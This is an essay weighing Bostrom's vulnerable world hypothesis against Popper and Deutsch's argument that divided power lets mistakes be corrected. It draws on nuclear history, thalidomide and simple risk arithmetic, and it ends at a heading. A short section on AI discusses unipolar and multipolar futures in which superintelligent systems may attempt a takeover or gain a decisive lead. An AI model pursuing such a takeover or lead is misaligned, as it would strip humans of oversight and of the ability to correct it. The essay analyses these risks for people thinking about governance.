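# The vulnerable world argument against pluralism as a means of error correction

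## What the dispute is about

The vulnerable world argument is an objection to an old case for dividing power. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch concluded that, because people who govern, invent and plan make mistakes, often without noticing, a society should keep power in several hands so that somebody can always expose a mistake and undo it. The objection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on destructive technology. If one laboratory, army or individual could some day devastate the world, a world with many independent actors might contain one who did it, and perhaps only far stronger policing or a world government could prevent that.

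Each side fears a different mistake that nobody could correct. Popper's followers fear a single authority that goes wrong after it has disarmed everyone who could resist it. Their opponents fear *defection*, in which one actor among many uses or releases a destructive technology against the interest of nearly everyone else, whether from malice, incentive or misjudgement, and no one survives to learn from it. The dispute is hard because reducing either danger increases the other. For example, an authority strong enough to stop every defector could also stop every critic.

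### Fallibilism and pluralism

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* defines fallibilism as the view that no belief ever has conclusive justification. The word comes from the nineteenth-century American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Fallibilists hold that however good the evidence for a belief, room for reasonable doubt remains. They need not think that all beliefs are false or that nobody knows anything. Most philosophers of knowledge are fallibilists, and most of them think that people know a good deal. In a 1982 lecture that The Marginalian (2017) quotes, Popper distinguished the true explanations that science searches for from certainty, which he said people cannot have: "All human knowledge is fallible and therefore uncertain."

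This alone implies nothing about how power should be distributed. The political conclusion needs a further step, which is roughly that if any plan may be wrong, a society's ability to find mistakes and change course matters more than the merits of its current plan. Critics who need the planner's permission to speak or to try something else are bad at finding mistakes. In this debate, *fallibilism* means the view that any belief, plan or institution may be mistaken, together with the demand that people keep the means of finding and correcting mistakes. *Error correction* means noticing that a policy, belief or ruler is bad and replacing it.

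*Pluralism* here means a world in which several independent centres of power can act, criticise and compete without one authority's permission. This is narrower than the everyday sense, so a government that tolerates many religions but no rival to itself does not qualify. Popper was wary of enlarging the state even for good ends. In a collection quoted by The Marginalian, he wrote that improvements that add to the state's power "often bring about the opposite of what we are seeking."

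### The single authority

The opposite of a plural world is a *singleton*, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart, or even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

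All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which is why anyone would want one. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, but this is a forecast rather than a recommendation.

A singleton could contain a wide variety of people and groups who pursue their own goals, as a liberal state does. A world republic with a critical press and free elections would still be a singleton, and it would correct many of its mistakes. But there would be no other countries, which Bostrom lists among the drawbacks. A badly run state today may lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors, or copy a more successful country, and none of that can happen when there is only one country. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies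 inside itself. A fallibilist will answer that those societies would exist only with the singleton's permission, which is incompatible with pluralism.

### The urn and the hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where the balls are ideas, discoveries and inventions. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent what they have invented. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A *black ball* is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. Nuclear weapons turned out grey because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physics might have allowed a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery.

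Bostrom himself says the picture is crude. If every colour came as a complete surprise, nobody could steer research towards safer inventions, so he adds textures that hint at a ball's colour. He also adds elastic bands between balls, so that drawing one can pull out others, and replaces the single hand with a crowd of scuffling prospectors. The crowd is the important correction for the dispute over pluralism, because in a plural world no one decides which ball comes out next. A ball's colour can also change. Bostrom speaks of vulnerabilities opening and closing, and a protective technology can close one.

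The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is, intuitively, that the urn holds at least one black ball. The precise version is a conditional. If technological development continues, then at some point people will acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. A world in that condition has three features:

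1. Limited capacity for preventive policing, that is, for stopping a destructive act before it happens as opposed to punishing it afterwards. States cannot watch and intercept people so reliably that an illegal act becomes virtually impossible, even an act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no dependable way of solving global coordination problems or protecting global commons, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
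3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few, the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" describes the present world. "Anarchy" usually refers to the lack of a government above states, but Bostrom also applies it to individuals, since even well-run countries do not prevent every murder. Societies can survive these failures when a murderer kills a handful of people, but could not if he could kill millions. How far the world would have to move away from this condition depends on the technology. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability according to whether malice, incentives or accident causes the damage.

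Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now more than a billion people and, as a share of humanity, more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the economy recovered most of the loss within a few years. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the default outcome becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He supposes that people who distrust government surveillance would still accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

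He also defines a stronger variant, the existential-risk version, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe. This means that either intelligent life originating on Earth goes extinct or its future potential is permanently ruined.

The choice between the two versions matters a great deal to the argument about error correction, because only the existential version describes a mistake that nobody can undo. An event that kills 15 per cent of humanity would be the worst thing that has ever happened, but it would leave 85 per cent alive, quite possibly with universities, elections and rival governments still working. The survivors could still find out what went wrong and change it. To argue from the ordinary version to an irreversible world authority, one must therefore add the premise that avoiding those deaths justifies some risk of *lock-in*, a state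 of affairs that can no longer be changed from inside or outside. The existential version doesn't automatically support a single authority either. A tyranny that never ended could also permanently ruin humanity's future, and would then be an existential catastrophe too.

### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, but he adds that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, because the world might leave the semi-anarchic condition in time. The paper is not a plea for world government, though it is easily mistaken for one.

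Bostrom's practical argument is also conditional on the world being vulnerable. A general ability to protect such a world would require much stronger preventive policing, which he thinks would mean ubiquitous surveillance, and much stronger global governance. He calls this a *pro tanto* reason to favour stronger policing and governance, one that counts but can be outweighed. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He doesn't estimate that probability, so he leaves open how strong the reason is.

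He gives little more than a short list of the downsides of such powers, and warns readers not to infer from this that the objections are weak. The paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments on surveillance and world government.

### Russell and the debate of 1945

The worry is much older than the name. According to the entry on the hypothesis in the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, earlier writers suggested versions of it without defining or analysing them carefully. The entry cites a speech by the philosopher Bertrand Russell as arguably an early case. Russell (1945) had already called for new political thinking in *The Atomic Bomb*, an article for the Glasgow paper *Forward* of 18 August, less than two weeks after Hiroshima. The printed version, *The Bomb and Civilization*, opens by setting the scientific triumph beside the "political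 and moral failure".

The Spectator's *Atoms and Politics* (1945) describes an inconclusive House of Lords debate that October, in which Lord Cherwell dismissed the fear that atomic power might escape control and disintegrate the universe. But the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada acknowledged in a joint statement that the bomb itself was a means of destruction against which there could be "no adequate military defence". Hansard (1945), the official record of Parliament, shows that the Lord Chancellor read their statement to the Lords on 15 November.

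Russell told the House of Lords on 28 November 1945 that the atomic bomb was in its infancy and would quickly become both far more destructive and far cheaper (Hansard 1945). He foresaw the hydrogen bomb. He also asked, "Is it possible for a scientific society to continue to exist", or must it destroy itself? He had no faith in treaties that merely prohibited the weapon, because a state that meant to fight would lose more by obeying the ban than by breaking it. He wanted an international body with sole control of atomic energy and enough strength to fight a great power, and he did not think the United Nations of 1945 was such a body. Once it existed, he expected it to be "a self-perpetuating system", a phrase he meant as a recommendation but which a fallibilist would find the most alarming in the speech.

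Other peers that afternoon raised other answers that people still discuss. The speaker just before Russell recalled hearing that Texas had once been the most courteous state in the Union, since every gentleman in the saloon carried a gun and was quick on the draw. He suggested that nations with bombs might be polite too, but thought this too big a risk to take. Viscount Maugham, who followed Russell, proposed giving the bomb to "trustees for humanity", either a council of the United Nations or a single nation such as the United States, because dictators arise from time to time even in countries that now seem peaceful. That is a good reason, but it is an equally good reason not to make a single nation the trustee.

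The Hoover Institution dates the English publication of Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, which he called his "war effort", to the same year as the call for a single power to control the atomic bomb. British readers therefore encountered this philosophical defence of divided power within months of that call.

Later events did not clearly support either side. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* (1969), Russell still thought that some form of control had been possible in 1945, before the arms race began. Bostrom writes that many of the bomb's makers had also favoured international control but had little say by then. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, the superpowers' arsenals later reached 70,000 warheads, and nine states now have nuclear weapons. Russell told the Lords that either war or civilized mankind would stop, but both have continued. Eighty years without another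 atomic attack is some evidence that armed rivals can restrain one another. But a single history cannot show whether the risk was small or the world was lucky, and scholars still disagree about how close the Cold War came to disaster.

Bostrom generalizes these earlier arguments by asking what it would take to protect people from the unknown dangers of future inventions. Russell discussed one weapon because, according to the philosopher Toby Ord, as cited on the EA Forum, nuclear energy was then the only known technology that could cause an existential catastrophe. Maugham said that no measures could protect people from every future invention, only from the dangers they already knew about.

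### How the question reached AI

Artificial intelligence entered the discussion early because it could produce either danger. In 2005 Bostrom named a superintelligent machine as one possible singleton, and a breakthrough in AI as one way for a single agency to gain a decisive lead over everyone else. In the later paper he presents AI as a source of the other danger, describing a race in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or give up the lead to someone more reckless.

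Writers on AI now speak of *unipolar* and *multipolar* worlds. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a 2025 post, treats these as the ends of a scale. At the unipolar end, a single superintelligent system under one global authority keeps order through strict surveillance. At the multipolar end, many AI systems, people and mixtures of the two cooperate under shared rules. The dangers the post lists are those of the older argument. More actors gain the ability to launch civilization-threatening attacks when there are many systems, and any of the systems may attempt a takeover. A mistaken set of values may become permanent when there is only one, and a single accident or theft may compromise everything. The post leans towards the multipolar side but claims only that people have explored it too little.

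The same trade-off appears in practical policy. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* sorts its scenarios partly by whether one actor dominates AI development or several compete. It says that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, prevent the concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse. Analysts also disagree about which of these worlds is coming. Chatham House argues that trends from 2025 and early 2026 may lead to a multipolar and fragmented AI industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that self-improving systems could give the leading powers an advantage that others can never overcome.

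People disagree about whether having several powerful AI systems, rather than one, would make it easier to recover from a bad one. Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose developers build five systems, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of having harmful aims. The chance that all five are bad is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With a single system, both chances are 10 per cent. Five systems are therefore far safer than one if sound systems can help people contain a bad one, since all five would have to be bad to cause disaster. But if one bad system is enough to ruin everyone, building five is about four times as dangerous as building one.

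The figures are invented, and independence is a strong assumption. Five developers who use similar methods and data may all make the same mistake, and the more their failures coincide, the closer both results move to 10 per cent. Which calculation applies depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning how hard it is to cause a given harm compared with how hard it is to prevent or contain it. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, says that this balance in cyberwarfare will help decide whether a single AI system comes to dominate or several hold each other in check.

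## How independent rivals find and correct mistakes

The hope that sound actors can contain a bad one is much older than AI. Popper gave it its best-known political form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He thought Plato had created a lasting confusion in political philosophy by making "Who should rule?" its central question. The question invites answers like the wisest, the best or the workers, which are hard to argue with but don't help when the supposedly wise ruler turns out not to be wise. Popper suspected that rulers had rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and had often been below it. He therefore asked how to organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers could not do too much damage.

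Popper called a government a democracy if its citizens can remove it without bloodshed, for example at an election, and a tyranny if they need a successful revolution, which in most cases never comes. He claimed that a bad policy in a democracy is preferable to submission to a tyrant, however wise, as long as people can still work for a peaceful change. His whole argument depends on that condition, and he did not claim that majorities are usually right, or even that democracies choose better policies than a benevolent tyrant would.

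This definition lets democrats avoid an old paradox. Suppose a majority votes to hand power to a dictator. Someone who thinks all legitimate power comes from the majority must oppose the dictator for ending majority rule, but also obey him because the majority chose him. Rule by the wisest has the same defect, since the wisest person may decide that somebody else should rule. Popper's democrat starts instead from a decision to resist tyranny. He accepts the result of a vote because doing so keeps the institutions working, but he remains free to think the result wrong and campaign against it.

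Popper also wanted institutions that balance the rulers' power against other powers. He denied that political power is by nature unchecked, arguing that even the most powerful tyrant depends on his secret police and hangmen and has to make concessions to them. He thought this would hold as long as no one man could gather enough physical power to dominate all the others.

Popper still supported enforcement. He wanted the state to protect people from "anybody who has the larger fists or the bigger guns", and he favoured worldwide institutions against armed aggression, which he did not think especially difficult to build. So opponents of global policing cannot simply claim him as an ally. Presumably he would have asked the same question about a world police force that he asked about any government, which was how people could get rid of those in charge.

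### Why Popper preferred small reforms

Popper was just as cautious about what a government should attempt once in office. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his defence of democracy comes largely from his views on scientific method, and the connection is clearest in his advice on reform. Popper's *Utopian engineer* draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match. His *piecemeal engineer* looks for the most urgent evils and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the arbitration courts. If a small reform goes wrong, "the damage is not very great, and a re-adjustment not very difficult."

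His reasons are mostly about information. People learn how an institution works by changing it while most of its surroundings stay the same. Rebuilding a whole society also causes years of inconvenience, so the planner has to ignore many complaints, and he cannot suppress the unreasonable ones without suppressing reasonable ones too. Even a benevolent dictator therefore has trouble finding out whether his measures do what he intended. The work also takes so long that his successors may want a different society, which would make the earlier sacrifices pointless.

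Popper argued that an engineer can design an entire factory in advance only because he and others have already made all kinds of mistakes on smaller projects.

### Deutsch on problems and mistakes

Deutsch took this argument from Popper and greatly broadened it. Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch* reproduces many of the main passages of Deutsch's book. Deutsch's fallibilism denies that any authority can certify an idea as even probable. People who believe they have found a secure foundation try to protect their ideas from change, while fallibilists try to improve theirs.

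Deutsch then argues that problems are soluble. By this he means that people with the right knowledge could achieve any physical transformation that no law of nature forbids. If no law forbids curing a disease or deflecting an asteroid, people could learn to do it. He holds that new problems will always arise, because knowledge is always incomplete, but that no problem is bound to defeat people, and he makes no exception for threats to civilization.

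This claim is weaker than it sounds. In a passage on *The Principle of Optimism*, Deutsch presents optimism as a way of explaining failure rather than a prophecy of success. He says people fail because they "did not know enough, in time." Timing matters because the laws of physics may permit a defence against some weapon, but they do not guarantee that anyone will think of it before somebody uses the weapon.

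If solutions come from knowledge, and knowledge grows when people find their mistakes, then the worst thing a society can do is lose its ability to find them. Deutsch applies this to Easter Island, whose people may have ruined themselves by mismanaging their forests. Everybody makes mistakes, so he thinks we would need to explain why the islanders failed to correct theirs. He also contrasts open societies such as Athens, where criticism and innovation flourished, with closed ones such as Sparta, according to Times Higher Education's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Sparta won the war between them, however, so being good at correcting mistakes does not guarantee that a society can defend itself.

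Deutsch asks whether the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes could be "the only moral imperative", from which all the others follow. The line, reproduced by Quotewise, comes from a conversation between Socrates and the god Hermes, as Hall notes in *Do not destroy the means of error correction*, and Deutsch presents it as a question rather than a doctrine. The reasoning is that any other moral aim may be mistaken. People who give up free criticism for the sake of security, for example, also give up their best chance of learning that they had misunderstood what would make them secure.

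The political argument needs only the claim that destroying the means of correcting mistakes is worse than an otherwise similar mistake, because it tends to make other mistakes permanent. It doesn't require all of morality to follow from the duty not to destroy those means. That stronger claim is easy to doubt, since torturing someone seems wrong even if every critic remains free to object.

Deutsch's political test, which he calls "Popper's criterion", is how easily people can detect that a ruler or policy is a mistake and remove it without violence. This adds the detection of mistakes to Popper's definition of democracy, since citizens might be able to dismiss a government at any time and still not know which of its policies were failing.

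### From trial to replacement

Together, these arguments imply a sequence. Suppose ten countries need a way to pay for care in old age. Nobody knows which way works, so they try different schemes. After some years, one fund runs out of money while another still pays its bills. Critics at home and abroad compare the results. Some workers move to a country with a better scheme, and some governments copy it. If a government keeps a failed scheme, voters elect a new government, which changes the scheme.

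When countries choose independently, at least one is more likely to find a good scheme. Suppose each scheme has a 30 per cent chance of being good. An authority that imposes one scheme on ten countries has a 30 per cent chance of success. If the ten choose independently, the chance that at least one finds a good scheme is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, and the others can then copy it. The 30 per cent is invented, and the advantage shrinks if the countries imitate each other before they know the results.

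A single authority could run the same experiment in ten provinces, or allow the varied societies that Bostrom imagines inside a singleton, but it would decide when to stop a trial and what to publish. It is also unlikely to let any province try living without it. A critic who lives in another country, by contrast, is beyond the reach of the government he criticises. East Germany built a wall to stop its people leaving for the West, which suggests how damaging the comparison between the two was.

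Soviet planning shows how little critics can achieve when they have no rival to point to. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, explains that planners judged production partly by how much raw material it consumed, so sofas grew larger and chandeliers grew so heavy that they could pull out their ceiling fixtures. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev attacked the planners for using the wrong measures. Although he led the country, his remedy was to have the central planners set prices.

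Rivals are also a last resort when a country can no longer correct itself. By the time of the Second World War, Germans had no peaceful way to remove Hitler. Foreign armies ended his rule, in a war that killed tens of millions of people. That was a terrible way to correct a mistake, but if the same government had ruled the whole world, there would have been no foreign armies to stop it. Popper's argument is mostly about parties within one country, and fallibilists who want several independent powers in the world extend it to relations between countries.

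Adding more rivals does not always help. Popper and Deutsch both preferred plurality voting, which tends to produce two large parties, to proportional representation, which tends to produce many. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for Der Spiegel, Popper complained that voters stop holding any party responsible for what a coalition government does, and that a leader they have rejected may stay in office with a small party's help. In *From the archives* (1988), an article for The Economist, he added that with only two main parties, the loser has to take its defeat seriously. After two or three defeats in a row, its search for new ideas "may become frantic", which he thought healthy.

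He gave little evidence for this, and many countries with proportional representation change their governments and policies perfectly well. But he was right that rivals correct mistakes only if people can tell who is responsible for which result.

### Thalidomide

The history of the sedative thalidomide is a real example of this process, though a less tidy one than the ten imaginary countries. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in October 1957 as an unusually safe sleeping pill, and firms later sold it in more than 40 countries. Many doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused for more than a year to approve it without better evidence of its safety. East Germany's drug committee also rejected it.

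Kelsey distrusted the company's data on thalidomide, and early in 1961 she came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in long-term users. She did not yet know that the drug could injure an unborn child. The birth defects came to light in countries that used the drug, where Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, and William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, separately linked it to severely shortened or missing limbs in babies. Lenz warned Grünenthal in mid-November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug in West Germany within two weeks. The British distributor followed within days, but sales in Canada continued until March 1962, and the recall in Japan came later still.

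Thalidomide is usually estimated to have injured about 10,000 children worldwide, several thousand of them in West Germany. The United States recorded 17 cases, even though Richardson-Merrell had given samples of the drug to more than a thousand doctors. The United States had roughly three times West Germany's population, so if the drug had been used as widely there, it could well have injured another 10,000 children.

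A single world regulator that shared Kelsey's doubts about thalidomide would have done better than the separate national regulators did. But if it had shared the confidence of the officials who approved the drug, American women would have been exposed too. Nobody could have known in 1960 which view a world regulator would take, which is why a fallibilist would want several regulators. The contrast between countries also helped reformers afterwards. Congress tightened American drug law in October 1962, and Britain set up a committee on drug safety the following year.

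But the process didn't spare the children whose injuries revealed the mistake. Learning by trial and error has victims even when it works.

### What the process needs

People could correct this disaster because five conditions held. Error correction needs these conditions, and fallibilists usually take them for granted. The vulnerable world argument challenges them.

1. Someone survives. However many people a mistake harms, there must be others left to notice it and act.
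2. People can see the harm and trace it to its cause. Thalidomide produced a rare and striking injury. If it had made a common illness slightly more common, doctors might have prescribed it for decades.
3. There is time to respond. Thalidomide did its damage over about four years, so that even a late warning prevented a great deal of it. Elections are slower than a drug recall, since voters may have to wait years to dismiss a government.
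4. The damage stays limited. This asks for more than survival, because a society may have many survivors and no working courts, laboratories or newspapers. The harm must also stay mostly where somebody made the mistake. A West German approval did not put the drug in American pharmacies.
5. Others can stop or replace the actor that failed. Grünenthal was a company, subject to the law and to bad publicity. Nobody could have dealt with a nuclear-armed state in the same way.

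A black ball that killed everyone would violate all five. A permanent world tyranny would violate the last, even though many people would survive and might see exactly what was wrong.

### Errors that rivals correct badly

Even where all five conditions hold, rivals are much better at correcting some mistakes than others. They do best with mistakes that quickly and visibly hurt whoever makes them, such as a bad product or a price control that empties the shops, and badly with mistakes that everyone shares. Deutsch said in an interview with KERA (2011) that a few hundred years ago every reasonable person would have thought slavery was the natural state of some people. Comparing one slave-owning country with another would not have exposed that error. Competition did not reliably penalize slave owners either, because they took the profit while the slaves suffered the harm.

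Popper thought that anyone might have a useful criticism of public policy, but Shearmur (2023), in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, objects that it is unclear which institutions would carry such criticism to decision-makers. He adds that ordinary citizens often cannot judge the theories involved, and so need to defer, though critically, to fallible experts. With thalidomide, for example, parents could see that something was wrong with their children, but it took doctors to connect the injuries with a pill the mothers had taken months earlier.

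Alexander objects that Popper offers only two options, repairing one institution or rebuilding all of society. Some problems are so entangled that solving one makes another worse, so a reformer has to tackle them together. He borrows an image from evolutionary biology, in which better arrangements are higher points in a range of hills. Someone who only takes small steps uphill may get stuck on a low summit, where every small change makes things worse even though there is a much higher summit elsewhere. Independent rivals weaken this objection because they start from different places and may climb different hills. They help less when the problem comes from how they affect one another. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone, so its neighbours have little reason to copy it.

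The hardest mistake to catch is a gamble that usually succeeds. Suppose a cheap way of running a dangerous industry carries a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year. A country that uses it has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of getting through fifty years unharmed. During that time it will seem better run than its cautious neighbours, which pay every year for protection against something that has never happened, and if they judge by results, they will copy it.

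## Why a single defection can be fatal

When a country takes a risk that goes badly, other countries can still learn from it, provided they survive and can tell what went wrong. Bostrom's "black balls" are technologies that might leave no other countries to learn, or leave them unable to respond. He sorts the resulting vulnerabilities into four types, each of which removes different conditions for correcting mistakes.

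### Weapons that anyone could use

A *Type-1 vulnerability* exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly devastate civilization with it. In Bostrom's main example, a counterfactual history called "easy nukes", Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, also realises that anybody could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He has no good way to keep this secret. Telling other physicists why they should stop publishing would spread the idea, but without a reason they would probably carry on. If the government closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly.

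If individuals could each destroy a city, then nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many of them. They would not need to cooperate or even know of each other. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is beyond deterrence, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide. A few hundred who destroyed one city each would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

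Most people would survive the early attacks and know what had caused them. But they could not end the attacks by stopping or replacing the actor that failed, because each attack would come from somebody new, and the damage would accumulate. Tracing harm to its cause normally helps people correct a mistake, but here it would make things worse by publicizing the method.

A weapon can be harder to make and still create a Type-1 vulnerability if it does more damage. Bostrom compares two teams of five semi-skilled people who each work for a year. One team builds a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and in a world with such teams most cities might well escape. The other makes a biological agent that kills billions after one release. He calls this scenario "moderately easy bio-doom" and thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. It is the clearest case of a fatal defection because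 the disease would cross every border, there might be no time to develop a treatment, and the survivors might have no working laboratories.

### Rivals with reasons to do harm

The next two types require no fanatics. In a *Type-2a vulnerability*, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. By the mid-1960s each superpower could retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, largely because submarines were hard to find. In his "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that one explosion could destroy other warheads over a much wider area, and that nobody could detect a missile launch. The side that struck first would then have survived almost unharmed, or at least expected to. Two governments that wanted peace might each have attacked for fear that the other was about to.

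An attack of this kind leaves the victim no time to respond and destroys the rival who might have stopped or replaced the attacker. This is a problem for fallibilists, who count on rivals to restrain each other, because each rival has a reason to eliminate the other first. The winner and many people elsewhere would survive, but the winner might have no serious rival left and could become a singleton.

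A *Type-2b vulnerability* arises when a great many people each do slight damage for ordinary reasons. In Bostrom's hypothetical "worse global warming", greenhouse gases have several times their real effect and heat the Earth by 15 or 20 degrees rather than 3. The gases might also build up for years before anyone noticed much harm, leaving too little time to respond. The damage would spread far beyond the countries that caused it, and there would be no single culprit to replace. Bostrom suspects that half the world could take up a habit that would ruin everybody in order to save less than 1 per cent of their income.

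No single defection is fatal in this case, and catching a few fanatics would achieve nothing. But governments sometimes solve such problems by negotiation. Bostrom acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol successfully dealt with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and it did so without a world government.

### Accidents in a well-coordinated world

In a *Type-0 vulnerability*, responsible people devastate civilization by accident, because a technology they checked with ordinary care carries a hidden risk. Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", is a physics experiment that starts turning ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists who have studied this put the chance at practically zero. Bostrom worries more that such an analysis might contain a mistake.

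In 1954 American scientists predicted that their Castle Bravo bomb would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Fortunately, the Manhattan Project scientists had been right when they calculated that an atomic explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere.

If the planet is destroyed, all five conditions for correction fail. A single authority might not prevent this, because Bostrom defines this type of vulnerability as one where the people in charge would go ahead even if they were adequately coordinated, wrongly believing that the benefits exceed the costs. He contrasts this with a variant in which the Manhattan Project's leaders learn that the atmosphere has a 1 per cent chance of catching fire, and that they need ten more years of study to be sure. They might still test the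 bomb for fear that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom's term for this would be a Type-2a vulnerability, because rivalry drives the decision.

A world authority would have no rival like Hitler to fear, so it could wait the ten years. But it would choose who checked the calculation, and a physicist who found a mistake would have no other government to tell. Bostrom says in a note that rulers with strong powers of surveillance might be more or less prone to foolish decisions of this kind.

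### Whether such technologies could exist unnoticed

All four examples are invented or deliberately exaggerated, so a sceptic may doubt that the real world contains anything like them. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls this doubt the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. It is roughly the view that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He sees many possible positions between the friendly and the vulnerable world.

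One argument for a friendly world is that natural processes would have produced a catastrophe by now if it were easy. Nielsen replies that these processes combine things at random and have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations in billions of years. A scientist who understands a material can go straight to the dangerous combinations.

He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coat. Nothing burns there, so the inhabitants have never seen fire and would find the idea absurd. But once they had learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could start a fire that spread across the sands, because burning magnesium takes oxygen from carbon dioxide. Experts might not foresee such a danger. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said of the atomic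 bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives."

There is also no general law that great destruction must be expensive. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The main obstacle is getting the material.

Nielsen designed his planet to be flammable, so the example shows that people could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it, but not that they do.

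### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that n independent actors each have a probability p, in any given year, of committing a *terminal* act, meaning one that ends civilization for good. Each refrains with probability 1 − p, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The *hazard rate* is the probability of a terminal catastrophe in a given year, given survival so far. If each actor has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing one each year, nine actors, as many as there are nuclear-armed states, produce a risk of about 0.9 per cent a year. Two hundred actors, roughly the number of countries, produce about 18 per cent a year. Over ten years, the risk is about 9 per cent with nine actors and 86 per cent with 200. If individuals could make such weapons, a million people who each had a one-in-a-million chance of using them in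 a given year would produce a risk of about 63 per cent a year.

The same formula gave a 97 per cent chance that at least one of ten independent countries would find a good way to pay for old age. Independence makes it more likely that somebody will do something unusual, whether brilliant or disastrous. Everyone else can then benefit from a brilliant idea, but they also suffer the damage from a terminal act.

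The value of p is invented, and real estimates differ widely. According to Bostrom, President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while the security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller held that the risk was always very low. The number of actors is also hard to count. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner whom Bostrom cites, claims that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch American nuclear weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. The leaders of the August 1991 coup attempt at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. So nine states may contain many more than nine actors, and a world authority that kept its own arsenal would not necessarily reduce n to one.

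The formula also assumes that the actors decide independently. If all 200 always made the same choice, perhaps because they all relied on the same flawed advice, the yearly risk would be only 0.1 per cent, the same as for one actor. A shared crisis has an intermediate effect. Suppose nobody would act in nine years out of ten, but every actor had a 1 per cent chance of acting in the tenth. Each actor's average chance of acting would still be 0.1 per cent a year, but the average yearly risk would drop from 18 to about 9 per cent, because a second terminal act in the same year makes no difference. If the actors also frighten each other, as in "safe first strike", their fear raises p itself, which could offset this reduction.

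The result changes much more if actors can stop one another. When the others prevent 90 per cent of attempts, 200 actors produce a risk of about 2 per cent a year instead of 18 per cent. They would have to prevent about 95.5 per cent to make 200 actors as safe as nine who prevent nothing. Adding actors may even reduce the risk if each one can also stop the others. If every actor had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping any given attempt, the other 199 would fail to stop only about one attempt in 27,000. But this works only if an attempt takes long enough for someone to notice it and any one actor can stop it. Neither condition holds once somebody has released a pathogen.

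### Sotos's model

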